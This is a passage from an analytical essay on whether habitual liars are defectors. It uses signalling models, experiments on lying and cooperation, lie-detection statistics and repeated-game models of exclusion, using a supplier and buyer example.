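Poker players cooperate by agreeing to play with an unmarked deck and to pay what they lose, which benefits everyone who wants a game. A player who marks the cards or lies about being able to cover his debts defects against the others. A supplier's bluffing at poker gives a buyer no reason to refuse him a contract, but she might refuse if he does not pay his losses.

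### Lies that everyone expects

People also exaggerate in business, where the two sides do have something to gain by working together. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender who wants to seem better than he is but has a reason not to lie, such as the risk of a fine, the work of faking the evidence or his own dislike of lying.

In Kartik's main example, applied here to the supplier, the quality of the supplier's steel, *t*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants to act on the true quality, while the supplier wants her to act as if it were *t* + *b*. If he claims a quality *m*, lying reduces his payoff by *k*(*m* − *t*)², so large lies hurt him disproportionately more than small ones. ρ(*t*) is the claim he makes when the true quality is *t*.

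If every quality leads to a different claim, the buyer can work back from the claim to the truth. By claiming slightly more, the supplier would then pass for someone with slightly better steel. In equilibrium, what he would gain from this must equal the extra cost of the larger lie. Passing for a supplier whose steel is better by a small amount d*t* gains him 2*b* d*t*, and the larger claim costs him 2*k*(ρ − *t*) dρ. Setting the two equal gives

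ρ′(*t*) = *b* / [*k*(ρ(*t*) − *t*)].

If the supplier with the worst steel tells the truth, so that ρ(0) = 0, the solution is

e^(−*k*ρ/*b*) = 1 − (*k*/*b*)(ρ − *t*).

With *b* = 1/8 and *k* = 1/4, a supplier whose steel has a quality of 0.3 claims it is about 0.67. The buyer expects this exaggeration and correctly concludes that the quality is 0.3. If he truthfully said 0.3, he would mislead her, because she would assume that he was exaggerating as usual and put the quality at about 0.07. He would be better off if all suppliers told the truth and buyers believed them, since he would then avoid the cost of lying. But he can't bring this about alone.

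The correction fails near the top of the scale, because nobody can claim more than 1. In the simplest equilibrium with these numbers, every supplier whose steel is better than about 0.55 claims a quality of 1, and the buyer treats all of their steel as if its quality were about 0.77. She is right on average, but she overrates steel of quality 0.6 and underrates steel of quality 0.95.

She also needs to know that suppliers exaggerate. Kartik and colleagues consider a sender who addresses many receivers at once, on a scale with no upper limit. A fraction α of the receivers are naive and take him literally. If he exaggerates by an amount *i*, the naive receivers overestimate by *i* and the others not at all, so the average error is α*i*. He wants this average to equal his bias *b*, so he exaggerates by *b*/α, which misleads each naive receiver more when a smaller fraction are naive. Suppose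 he wants buyers to rate his steel 2 grades too high on average. He exaggerates by 4 grades if half of them are naive, and by 20 if only a tenth are.

Financial analysts have exaggerated to mixed audiences like this one. Crawford describes Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst who gave no internet stock either of the two lowest of five ratings between 1999 and 2001. He kept recommending LifeMinders in public while its shares fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, but disparaged it in private emails. Regulators later fined him and banned him from the industry for life. An investor who noticed that he never used the lowest ratings could discount the others, but the same ratings could exploit an investor who took "buy" literally and cost her most of her money.

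### The damage to other people's statements

A defender of the definition can accept these cases and argue that they leave out a wider harm. Buyers and suppliers need statements to fix dates, describe goods and make promises, and those statements are useful only if they are usually true. The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* develops the point with signalling games, in which senders and receivers come to attach a meaning to a signal because both gain when the receiver gets the right answer. A liar depends on this shared meaning, but with enough lies the signal stops meaning anything. On this view, every lie slightly weakens the signals that all speakers need, so it benefits the liar at the group's expense.

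A simple calculation shows how the damage would spread. Suppose that half of all orders run late. Honest suppliers say so when it happens, but a fraction λ of suppliers say "on time" about every order. If the buyer can't tell one supplier from another, the chance that an order is late when she hears "on time" is

(λ/2) / [(1 − λ)/2 + λ] = λ/(1 + λ).

With no liars the chance is zero. It is about 9 per cent if a tenth of suppliers lie, and a third if half of them do. If they all lie it is a half, the same as if she had not asked. Each liar does only slight damage, but the honest suppliers share it, because she now inspects their goods and doubts their dates as well.

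This is a serious argument, and it applies to some white lies that seem harmless one at a time but can do harm as a habit. A supervisor who praises one bad report may help everyone involved. If she praises every report, nobody learns anything from her praise, and the employees who did good work get no credit for it.

But how far the damage spreads depends on how hearers respond. If the buyer knows which supplier lied to her, she can discount his delivery dates and still believe everyone else's, so he mainly damages his own credibility. A bluff at poker or Nick's lie on a game show gives her no reason to doubt delivery dates. The argument succeeds where hearers rely on a kind of statement and can't tell who abuses it. It doesn't show that other lies are defections, or that the honest defector, who tells the truth but ships shoddy goods, is cooperative.

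### A narrower definition

It makes sense to call a habitual liar a defector toward a particular partner, in a particular kind of dealing, if he regularly gets her to rely on false statements and profits from this at her expense. One such lie is a single defection and doesn't make him a defector. The partner may be a whole market if the people who rely on his statements can't tell him from honest speakers.

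The supplier fits this description if he won the buyer's orders by giving her delivery dates he knew were false, and she paid crews to wait for goods that had not arrived. He defected against her over dates even if he always shipped sound steel at the agreed price. He told just as many lies to a customer who always added two weeks to his dates, but he did not exploit that customer in this way. If the buyer starts adding two weeks too, he may keep lying to her, and even keep trying to exploit her, without succeeding.

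To conclude from his dates that he would also cheat her over the steel, she would need evidence that people who lie about one thing tend to cheat at another.

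## Do people who lie cooperate less, and how do others treat them?

If people who lie also cheat more often than others, a buyer who catches a supplier giving false dates has reason to doubt his steel too. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of this idea with surveys, diaries and games played for money. Few have checked whether the same people who tell everyday lies also break bargains, so much of the evidence is indirect.

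### A few people tell most of the lies

Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, used an online consumer survey to ask about 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, but 59.9 per cent of respondents reported none. Half of all the reported lies came from 5.3 per cent of the sample, who reported an average of nearly 16 each, including one person who reported 53.

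The survey told respondents that most people think a lie occurs whenever someone intentionally tries to mislead, and it counted true statements that leave out essential details as lies. Some answers will therefore describe deception without a false statement. The figures also depend on people reporting their own lies honestly. Serota and Levine (2014) defend such self-reports by citing Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere, who found that people's reports of their own lying correlate with other measures of it.

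A survey about one day cannot show whether the people who told 16 lies do so every day. To find out, Serota, Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan asked 632 people to record their lies daily for 91 days. The participants were university students (Markowitz, 2022), so they may not represent other adults. They recorded more than 116,000 lies, or about two per person per day. According to UAB News (2021), about three quarters of them consistently told zero to two lies a day, while about 6 per cent averaged more than six. The top 1 per cent told more than 15 a day throughout the three months.

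Stable differences between people accounted for about 58 per cent of the variation in how many lies they told. The other 42 per cent came from day-to-day changes in the same person. So some people lie habitually, but a single day of frequent lying is weak evidence that someone is one of them.

The number of lies people tell is a poor guide to whether they are defectors. Nearly 90 per cent of the lies in the diaries were little white lies, so a student who praises every friend's haircut could rank among the most frequent liars without exploiting anyone. If the supplier told only five lies in a year, his diary would look honest on most days, even if each lie cost the buyer a crew's wages.

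In an earlier diary study, *Who Lies?* (Kashy and DePaulo, 1996), 77 students and 70 other adults took personality tests, then recorded their social interactions and lies for a week. Those who told more lies were more manipulative and more concerned with the impression they made, which fits the prediction that liars exploit others. But they were also more sociable. DePaulo and Kashy (1998) found that people told fewer lies per conversation to those they felt closest to, and that the lies they did tell them were more often meant to help. How often someone lies to strangers may therefore be a poor guide to how they treat a partner they care about.

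### Does honesty go with cooperation?

The largest body of evidence concerns a personality trait called Honesty-Humility, which researchers measure with questionnaires. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, combined 770 studies that compared people's personality traits with their choices in economic games. Across all the games, the correlation between Honesty-Humility and behaviour that benefits others was 0.20, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

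The correlation varied with what a player could do to the other person:

| What the player decides | Correlation with Honesty-Humility |
|---|---|
| How much money to give someone who cannot respond | 0.26 |
| How much to return to someone who has entrusted money to the player | 0.22 |
| Whether, or how much, to cooperate in a social dilemma | 0.18 |
| How much money to entrust to someone else | 0.11 |
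| What split to offer someone who can reject it | 0.09 |
| Whether to accept or reject a split | 0.02 |

Thielmann and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They expected Honesty-Humility to matter most where a player could exploit someone, and a player who can only accept or reject an offer cannot exploit anyone. Among social dilemmas, they also found a stronger link where the players' interests conflicted more sharply. The correlation for Honesty-Humility was nearly the same in studies with real money and studies with hypothetical payoffs, so the result does not seem to come from people claiming to be generous when it costs them nothing.

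A supplier who has taken payment in advance is in much the same position as the player entrusted with money. If honesty and trustworthiness are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.22 between them, about 57 per cent of suppliers who are more honest than the median would also be more trustworthy than the median, compared with 43 per cent of the less honest suppliers. The buyer would do slightly better by choosing from the more honest half, but she would often be wrong about a particular supplier.

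Even this may overstate how well she could predict. Thielmann and colleagues corrected their correlations for measurement error, so an actual questionnaire score would predict a little less well. The figure of 0.22 comes from only seven samples. Honesty-Humility is also broader than honesty. Thielmann (2023), in *Cheating to benefit others*, quotes a definition of it as "the tendency to be fair and genuine in dealing with others". Part of the correlation may therefore show only that people who describe themselves as fair tend to behave fairly, whether or not they lie.

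Past cooperation appears to predict future cooperation better than general honesty does. Thielmann and colleagues cite research in which people's behaviour in one game correlated at about 0.40 with their behaviour in another, and at 0.70 to 0.80 when they played the same game again. If the buyer can find out whether the supplier shipped sound goods to his other prepaid customers, she will probably learn more from that than from his general honesty.

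Two studies link cheating in the laboratory to dishonesty outside it. Potters and Stoop (2016), in *Do Cheaters in the Lab Also Cheat in the Field?*, had participants play a game in which they could earn more by misreporting a private choice. The researchers then deliberately overpaid some of them by bank transfer and asked by email whether the amount was correct. Participants with suspiciously high earnings in the game were less likely to report the overpayment. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2018), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, recruited public transport passengers and found that those who were more dishonest in laboratory tasks were more likely to travel without a ticket.

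Fare-dodging resembles defection in a social dilemma, because the passenger saves the fare while others pay for the service. These two experiments therefore support the prediction more directly than the questionnaires do. But both measured cheating for personal profit at an institution's expense. They suggest that someone who lies for gain in one setting may take unfair gains in another, but they don't show the same for someone who lies out of politeness or to protect a colleague.

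### Lying in order to cooperate

People can also lie because they are cooperating. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, tested this with pairs of players. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the result. The second player saw the report, then rolled a die in private and reported that result too. If the reports matched, each player received that number of euros, so a pair of sixes paid six euros each. If the reports differed, neither received anything. Each pair played 20 rounds.

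Honest pairs would be expected to match in 16.7 per cent of rounds, but the 20 pairs in the main experiment reported matches in 81.5 per cent. Nobody could tell whether a particular report was false, but chance could hardly explain a difference this large. Both players contributed to the lying. First players reported an average roll of 5.02, when honest rolls would average 3.5, and half of the second players claimed a match in every round.

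When people played both roles themselves, they reported matches in 55 per cent of rounds. Many were therefore willing to lie for their own benefit, but they lied more when a partner shared the profit. In another version, the second player earned one euro whatever happened, while the first player still needed a match. Second players had no financial reason to lie, but these pairs still reported matches in about 41 per cent of rounds, so some second players must have lied purely to benefit their partner.

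A partner's lies also seem to have encouraged players to lie. Five of the first players reported a six in all 20 rounds, and all five of their partners claimed a match every time. In the other 15 pairs, only five second players claimed a match in every round. The study was small, but Weisel and Shalvi repeated the main experiment with another 20 pairs in Britain and found similar levels of lying.

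Later experiments suggest the average effect is smaller. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 experimental treatments in which 10,923 people could lie to increase their group's earnings. In the 32 treatments that used Weisel and Shalvi's game with equal payoffs for both players, second players reported matches 52 per cent of the time on average, well below the earlier 81.5 per cent but about three times the honest rate.

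To compare different tasks, Leib and colleagues placed each group's earnings on a scale from 0 (the earnings expected from honest reports) to 100 (the most the group could earn by lying). The average across all treatments was 35.6, but results varied so much between tasks that this average doesn't predict what will happen in any particular setting. They found no significant difference between published and unpublished results, which is some evidence against publication bias.

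Fraud has also damaged confidence in this field. In 2021 the journal *PNAS* retracted a well-known paper on honesty pledges because one of its experiments used fabricated data. Francesca Gino, who co-wrote it, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after an investigation of data in several papers, though she denies misconduct. Leib and colleagues included two other papers she co-wrote, which account for 19 of the 123 treatments and about 7 per cent of the participants. Most of those treatments used a puzzle task that showed little lying, so leaving them out would raise the average. The results for Weisel and Shalvi's game don't include any of them.

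The players in these experiments cooperate with each other at someone else's expense, like the executive who lied to customers about rising costs. In Weisel and Shalvi's main experiment, the pairs cost the experimenters an average of €8.56 per round, when honest pairs would have cost €1.16. A buyer who learned that a supplier had lied like this would have reason to worry if she would be paying for his lies, as the experimenters did, but less reason if she were his partner.

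In most of the treatments that Leib and colleagues analysed, the money that groups gained by lying came from the experimenters' budget. Groups lied less, by 17.5 points on the 100-point scale, when the money came from other participants or a charity. This effect came mainly from tasks in which group members reported at the same time, and it did not appear reliably in the others. Still, it suggests that at least some people who lie to an institution would hesitate to lie to a person they could harm.

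An experiment by Gross and De Dreu, described by Leib and colleagues, gives some support to the prediction that liars are bad partners. Gross and De Dreu classified people beforehand as rule followers or rule violators, then paired them with others of the same type. Pairs of rule violators scored about 41 on the scale and pairs of rule followers about 16. So people bring some of their dishonesty with them, though a partner can draw out more of it. But the rule violators also earned more for each other in this game, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would have cheated one another if the rules had let them.

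The equal payoffs largely removed the chance for liars to exploit each other. Real conspirators usually have to divide the proceeds, and one may be able to keep the other's share. How well liars cooperate under those conditions is a separate question, and the one that would matter most to a supplier's accomplice.

### How people respond to a partner who has lied

People will sometimes pay to punish a lie, even when the lie doesn't change the outcome they are reacting to. In *Truth or Consequences* (Brandts and Charness, 2003), one player sent another a message about the move he intended to make. Both then chose their moves at the same time, and the sender was free to depart from his message. Afterwards the receiver could pay to reduce the sender's earnings. Receivers punished an unfavourable move more often if it followed a false message.

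Brandts and Charness found that when senders made the same unfavourable move, people objected more strongly if the sender had lied. A supplier who lies about shoddy goods can therefore expect more anger than the goods alone would cause.

A lie can also make lost trust harder to restore. In *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), participants repeatedly decided whether to entrust money to a partner, who at first behaved badly. Trust recovered if the partner then behaved well for several rounds, and a promise to do better made it recover faster. If the partner had also deceived them, the promise was less effective, and trust did not fully recover during the experiment, even after an apology, a promise and a run of good behaviour.

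Participants' trust in a deceptive partner partly recovered, so the penalty was milder than Hume's, under which a liar is never trusted again. This looks more like discounting than disqualification. But the experiment was short, and the partners were strangers with no other reason to deal with each other, so it cannot show whether a buyer would still hold the supplier's false dates against him after two years of punctual deliveries.

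People respond very differently to lies that help someone, and Thielmann notes that observers tend to judge such lies as more moral than telling the truth. Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial Lies*, tested whether people also trust the liar more. In several studies, participants either saw someone tell a lie that benefited another person or received the benefit themselves, then decided how much money to pass to the liar in a trust game. They passed more to people who had told helpful lies than to people who had told the truth at the other person's expense. When Levine and Schweitzer separated the effect of the lie from that of the intention behind it, the intention mattered far more.

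The amount people pass in a trust game depends on whether they expect the other player to be kind. To measure whether people believed what a liar said, Levine and Schweitzer used another game, in which a player could rely on a partner's statement or pay to verify it. In this game, helpful lies reduced trust. A buyer may reasonably expect kind treatment from a supplier who lied to save a colleague's job, and still check every date he gives her.

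Together these experiments suggest that people treat liars differently depending on the lie. They punish a lie that comes with a harmful act, and they forgive or even reward a lie told out of kindness. Someone who wants to disqualify every habitual liar would have to persuade people to ignore this distinction. They might be wrong to make it, but the experiments on helpful lies suggest that they have learned to judge a person's goodwill separately from his accuracy, and a buyer, for example, often needs to know about both.

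Honest people may also keep a dishonest partner because his lies are profitable. In an experiment published in 2018 by Jörg Gross and colleagues, pairs played a version of Weisel and Shalvi's game, and some participants could later switch partners. Dishonest players looked for partners who would also lie. Honest players did not lie themselves, but they stayed with partners who lied for them. Gross and colleagues called this ethical free riding.

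The payoffs in Weisel and Shalvi's game show how tempting it is to stay with a lying partner. An honest first player with an honest partner can expect about €0.58 a round, because they are paid only when their rolls match, which happens one time in six. If the partner always claims a match, the honest player can expect €3.50 without lying. Leaving the liar would therefore cost nearly €3 a round. Any policy of shutting out liars would have to rely on people like this honest player to enforce it, and they would give up money to protect someone else.

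### Can people tell who is lying?

A buyer can shut out liars only if she can recognise them, and most people are not much better at this than chance. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or special equipment. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

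The figure becomes worse when most people are honest. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 suppliers are habitual liars, which is close to the share of people who told half of the lies in the 2010 survey. A judge talks to each supplier once. For simplicity, assume that every habitual liar lies to the judge, that everyone else tells the truth, and that the judge is right 54 per cent of the time about both groups. The results would be:

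| | Judged to be lying | Judged to be honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Habitual liars** | 27 | 23 | 50 |
| **Honest suppliers** | 437 | 513 | 950 |
| **Total** | 464 | 536 | 1,000 |

Only 27 of the 464 suppliers the judge flags are liars, or 5.8 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if she had picked suppliers at random. If she refused to deal with the suppliers she flagged, she would turn away 437 honest ones and still deal with 23 of the liars.

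Bond and DePaulo found that people tend to believe what they hear, correctly identifying 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies. At these rates, the judge would accuse about 24 liars and 371 honest suppliers. She would accuse fewer honest people, but 94 per cent of her accusations would still be wrong.

Serota and colleagues argue that the uneven distribution of lies matters for experiments on lie detection, because the mix of lies and truths in those experiments may not match the mix in everyday life. In the three-month diaries, lies made up about 7 per cent of all communication. Someone who believed everything would be right about 93 per cent of the time, compared with only about 60 per cent for someone with the detection rates that Bond and DePaulo found. Believing people therefore leads to fewer errors, but not always to smaller losses, since one false claim about a large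 order may cost more than many needless checks.

Listening to a supplier several times would help, but slowly. If the judge is right 54 per cent of the time, she is 54/46, or about 1.17, times as likely to flag a liar as she is to flag an honest supplier. The odds that a supplier is a habitual liar start at 1 to 19. Even if her judgments of each statement were independent and habitual liars lied every time, she would have to flag the same supplier 19 times in a row before he was more likely to be a liar than not. In practice, her errors would not be independent, because a nervous but honest supplier may look dishonest every time he speaks.

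The buyer does much better with records than by judging the supplier's manner. She can compare the dates he promised with the production schedule he had at the time. Suppose that such checks identify 90 per cent of habitual liars and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of honest suppliers. She would then flag 45 liars and about 48 honest suppliers, so about half of those she accused would still be innocent. The result would be worse if rivals could plant false records.

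She also needs to know how many of the liars would cheat her. The experiments don't give a figure for suppliers, so suppose that 10 per cent of honest suppliers would ship shoddy goods and that habitual liars are twice as likely to. If she refuses everyone her records flag, she avoids about 14 cheats and turns away about 79 suppliers who would have shipped sound goods. About 91 cheats remain among the suppliers she accepts, because most cheats are not habitual liars. She may still think the refusals worthwhile if a bad shipment would ruin her and other suppliers are easy to find. Her count also leaves out suppliers who stay honest because they fear being refused.

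## When does the threat of lost trust keep a speaker honest?

The best reason for a buyer to threaten to stop trading with suppliers who lie is that the threat can keep them honest. A count of refusals misses this effect, because it leaves out the supplier who tells the truth for fear of losing her as a customer. Whether the threat works depends on what he could gain by lying, how much he values the trade he would lose, and how often she would find out.

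Suppose that the two meet again and again, and that she judges him only by her own experience with him. In each round he gets 2 if he deals honestly, 5 if he lies about the date and she relies on the lie, and 0 if she refuses to deal with him. His discount factor is 0.9, so a payoff of 2 in the next round is worth 1.8 to him now.

### How long exclusion has to last

If the buyer catches every lie and never deals with a liar again, a supplier who is always honest expects a total of

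2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ),

where δ is the discount factor. A supplier who lies gets 5 and then nothing. Honesty pays at least as well if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 0.6. At 0.9 the honest supplier expects 20, four times what the liar gets, so the threat is much harsher than it needs to be.

A lie brings the supplier 3 more than honesty in the round when he tells it. If the buyer refuses to deal with him for the next *T* rounds and then takes him back, he loses 2 in each of those rounds. When he is deciding whether to lie, that loss is worth

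2(δ + δ² + … + δ^*T*).

With δ = 0.9, his loss is 1.8 from one round of exclusion and 3.42 from two, so two rounds are enough to deter him. If she catches only half of his lies, his expected loss halves to 2.44 for three rounds and 3.10 for four, so she needs four.

Deterring a less patient supplier takes a longer exclusion. At a discount factor of 0.7, she needs to exclude him for three rounds even if she catches every lie, and at 0.6 only permanent exclusion deters him. The discount factor also reflects the chance that the relationship will end, so a supplier who plans to leave the trade soon is harder to deter. If both of them know which order will be the last, he has nothing to lose by lying about it. She will expect this and refuse the order, so he has nothing to lose by lying about the one before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier order.

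### False alarms

So far the buyer has never accused an honest supplier. Suppose that she still catches half of all lies, but also wrongly concludes that he lied in 5 per cent of the rounds when he was honest. (A bridge closes, for example, and she doesn't believe him.) Write *d* for the chance that she catches a lie, *f* for the chance of a false alarm, and *V* for the total that an honest supplier expects at the start of a round in which she deals with him. He gets 2 now. In the next round he is either still in business with her or starting an exclusion of *T* rounds:

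*V* = 2 + δ[(1 − *f*)*V* + *f*δ^*T* *V*].

Solving for *V* gives

*V* = 2 / [1 − δ(1 − *f*) − *f*δ^(*T*+1)].

If he lies once and is honest afterwards, he expects

5 + δ[(1 − *d*)*V* + *d*δ^*T* *V*].

Subtracting this from the first equation shows that honesty is at least as good if

δ(*d* − *f*)(1 − δ^*T*)*V* ≥ 3.

With *d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, the results are:

| Length of exclusion | Honest supplier's expected total (*V*) | Left side of the condition | Does it deter lying? |
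|---|---|---|---|
| **4 rounds** | 17.3 | 2.41 | no |
| **5 rounds** | 16.9 | 2.80 | no |
| **6 rounds** | 16.5 | 3.13 | yes |
| **Permanent** | 13.8 | 5.59 | yes |

Four rounds of exclusion were enough without false alarms, but the buyer now needs six. False alarms weaken the threat because the supplier may be excluded even if he is honest, and because the trade he would lose by lying is worth less to him. An honest supplier expects about 16.5 under the six-round rule and 13.8 under permanent exclusion, compared with 20 without false alarms. Under permanent exclusion, the buyer would lose more than half of her honest suppliers within 14 rounds. Under the six-round rule, an honest supplier trades with her for 20 rounds on average before a false alarm, then sits out six, so he misses about 23 per cent of the rounds. If she also gains 2 from each honest round and has nobody else to buy from,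 she loses as much as he does.

When either rule works, no supplier lies, so every supplier the buyer shuts out is honest. She can work this out, but she still has to refuse each one for the full six rounds, because a supplier who expected her to relent would have no reason to tell the truth. She does this to keep the threat believable, not because of what kind of partner the supplier is. So even a buyer who thinks liars make good partners could have a reason to exclude them, though not for life.

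Permanent exclusion does have the advantage of deterring lies that are more profitable. The six-round rule fails if the supplier gains more than about 5.1 from a lie, while permanent exclusion works up to about 7.6. To deter a lie worth 7, the buyer would need to exclude him for 19 rounds. A buyer who doesn't know how much her supplier could gain by lying may therefore want a longer exclusion than one based on these numbers, or some other penalty, such as a deposit he forfeits if he lies.

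### Honesty as an investment

Even a buyer who never makes mistakes can't deter every lie. Her future trade is worth at most 18 to the supplier, and he would earn 2 by being honest in the current round, so he has at most 20 to lose. If a lie on one very large order would bring him 30, he will lie and accept permanent exclusion.

A supplier who sees such an order coming has a reason to be honest until it arrives. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this situation, in which people must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know and who may be an enemy. That person becomes credible by repeatedly giving them accurate and valuable information, and may at some point gain by using that credibility to deceive them. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) explains that the bad adviser in Sobel's model wants the opposite of what the decision maker wants, but sometimes tells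 her the truth to build his reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

A record of honest small orders reassures the buyer only to the extent that an enemy would have been tempted to lie about some of them. Suppose half of new suppliers are enemies, and enemies stay honest about every small order while they wait for a large one. After ten honest small orders, the chance that her supplier is an enemy is still one half. If enemies lied about one small order in ten and she caught every lie, the same record would lower that chance to about 26 per cent.

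A buyer who disqualifies habitual liars would therefore accept a patient enemy who has not yet lied and refuse a supplier who has lied about five dates but would never steal a large deposit. She should consider the sizes of the orders as well as the number of lies. If the supplier has been honest when a lie would have brought him 15, she has some reason to trust him when a lie would bring him 10, but she can infer little about either case from a hundred honest orders on which a lie would have brought him 1. She can also keep each order small enough that a lie is never worth more than the trade he would lose.

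Reputation still has value, because an enemy delivers what he promised while he is building trust, and the buyer benefits. Sobel argues that reputation can justify long-term arrangements without binding contracts. In the example, dealings stay honest as long as no single order makes cheating too tempting.

### Honest advisers who lie

Fear for one's reputation can also make an honest person lie. In Morris's example, a social scientist who is not racist has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to address racism. She is advising a policy maker who shares her goals. If she tells him what she thinks, he will think she is more likely to be racist and give less weight to her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend affirmative action, even though she cares only about getting good policies.

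The same problem could arise if the buyer hired an inspector to judge whether a batch of steel is sound. Suppose half of all batches are sound, and inspectors judge a batch correctly three times in four. Half of the inspectors are honest and want the buyer to make the right decision. The other half take money from the supplier and always say "sound". The buyer orders more steel if she thinks it is more likely to be sound, and later finds out whether it was.

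If honest inspectors report what they believe, her opinion of an inspector will change as follows:

| Report | The steel turns out to be | Chance that the inspector is honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Before any report** | | 50% |
| **"Sound"** | sound | 43% |
| **"Sound"** | defective | 20% |
| **"Defective"** | either | 100% |

An inspector who correctly says "sound" loses credibility, because corrupt inspectors say it more often than honest ones. One who says "defective" proves his honesty even if he is wrong. So an honest inspector who believes the steel is sound has a reason to call it defective, because the buyer will then listen to him next time.

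He won't always do this, because the lie makes her current decision worse, and he cares about that too. Morris considers two inspections and measures the harm from a bad decision by the square of the error. With the numbers above, if corrupt inspectors care equally about both inspections, honest inspectors can be relied on to tell the truth as long as the second inspection matters to them at most about 12 times as much as the first.

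Morris proves that if the second inspection matters enough, the first report carries no information. As honest inspectors say "defective" more often, the buyer takes the word less seriously. Saying it falsely then does less immediate harm, so honest inspectors have even less reason to hold back. Corrupt inspectors also gain less by saying "sound", because the buyer no longer believes it and saying it damages their reputation more. In the supplier's case, by contrast, caring more about the future always made lying less attractive.

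Reputation can still help the buyer on balance. Corrupt inspectors may give less biased reports to protect their reputations, and she learns something about who is corrupt. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice, depending on the model's parameters.

His result also requires the buyer to suspect a bias in a known direction. If bad inspectors always wanted her to make the wrong decision, as in Sobel's model, an honest inspector would lose nothing by telling the truth. The inspector's information must be imperfect too. If inspectors never made mistakes, the buyer could treat any false report as proof of corruption, and inspectors who cared enough about the future would tell the truth.

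An inspector who has never said anything suspicious may therefore have lied to the buyer several times, even though his interests match hers exactly. He would have lied for what he saw as her own good, because she was ready to stop listening to anyone who sounded corrupt. She could reduce his temptation to lie by paying him for accurate reports. Morris leaves such contracts out of his model but notes that a decision maker who could commit to one would generally want to.

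### Lies that nobody can prove

A supplier who fears exclusion can also switch to lies that the buyer can't detect. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2019) tested this through experiments in a Lyon laboratory with 579 people, mainly students. In each round a "project manager" privately saw three cards, each with a 50 per cent chance of showing a star, and reported a number of stars to an investor. The investor then chose whether to keep 100 tokens or invest them. The computer drew one of the three cards and showed it to both players. An investment returned 300 tokens if the card had a star and 30 if it was blank. The manager got 230 tokens if the investor invested and 30 otherwise, whatever the card showed.

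A manager who falsely claimed three stars could be caught, because a blank card would prove the lie. A false claim of two stars was safe, because either kind of card was consistent with it. The players went through 27 rounds without knowing the number in advance. In one treatment, 42 managers met a randomly chosen investor in each round, and in another, 39 managers kept the same investor throughout.

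| | New investor each round | Same investor throughout |
|---|---|---|
| **False announcements, all managers** | 50.4% | 30.5% |
| **Claimed three stars with none (always exposed)** | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| **Claimed three stars with one (exposed two times in three)** | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| **Claimed three stars with two (exposed one time in three)** | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| **Told a lie that no card could expose** | 52.1% | 46.7% |

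The last four rows show how often managers told each kind of lie when they had the chance, excluding managers who never lied. Reputation nearly eliminated the lies most likely to be exposed but had no statistically significant effect on the deniable ones. Among managers who lied, almost half of those who kept the same investor consistently claimed three stars only when they had three and otherwise told only lies they could deny. Fewer than a tenth of those who met a new investor each round did the same.

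The managers had good reason to fear exposure. Investors who kept the same manager invested in only 16 per cent of the rounds immediately after they caught him lying, and in 58 per cent after rounds in which they had not. Investors who met a new manager each time were about as willing to invest after catching a lie as before. But investors earned almost the same in both treatments, 154.9 tokens a round with a fixed manager and 154.7 with a changing one. Tergiman and Villeval estimate that those with a fixed manager would have earned about 164.5 if they had known the true number of stars.

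Not every deniable lie harmed the investor. With one star among the three cards, investing returned 120 tokens on average, more than the 100 from keeping the money, but few investors would risk it. A manager who reported two stars when he had one may therefore have helped them. But reporting two stars when he had none cost anyone who believed him 70 tokens, and 64 per cent of the lying managers with a fixed investor lied at least once when they had no stars.

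Investors did better when each had two fixed managers to choose from. They earned 180.1 tokens a round, partly because they had a second set of cards available and partly because they could punish a liar by switching to his rival instead of giving up investing. After catching a manager lying, they invested with him again in the next round only 10 per cent of the time. The managers were still no more honest, and 33 per cent of their announcements were false. Results were similar in a version where, after the twentieth round, the game had a fixed probability of continuing to each further round.

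Whether the threat of exclusion deters a supplier from lying depends on *d* − *f*, the chance of catching a lie minus the chance of a false alarm. If the buyer suspects honest suppliers as often as she suspects those who tell a particular kind of lie, this difference is zero and no exclusion is long enough to deter that lie. This is why the deniable lies survived, and why Gauthier's condition failed when exploiters could perfectly imitate cooperators.

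The investor may still detect a pattern in statements that she could never disprove one at a time. An honest manager would announce fewer than two stars in half of all rounds, so the chance that he would go ten rounds without such an announcement is about 1 in 1,000. The investor can also compare announcements with outcomes. When an honest manager announces two stars, the card shows a star 67 per cent of the time. For a manager who announces two whenever he has two or fewer, the figure is 43 per cent. Over 27 rounds, he would announce two stars about 24 times, and the investor would see about 10 stars instead of the 16 she would expect if those announcements were honest. That is strong evidence, but it takes nearly the whole experiment to collect, and a manager who lied less often would be harder to detect.

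Investors seemed to doubt their managers' announcements. When the computer guaranteed that an announcement of two stars was true, 97 per cent of those in the fixed pairs invested, but they invested only 73 per cent of the time when their manager announced it. They turned away some managers who did have two stars.

### Credit that a liar can win back

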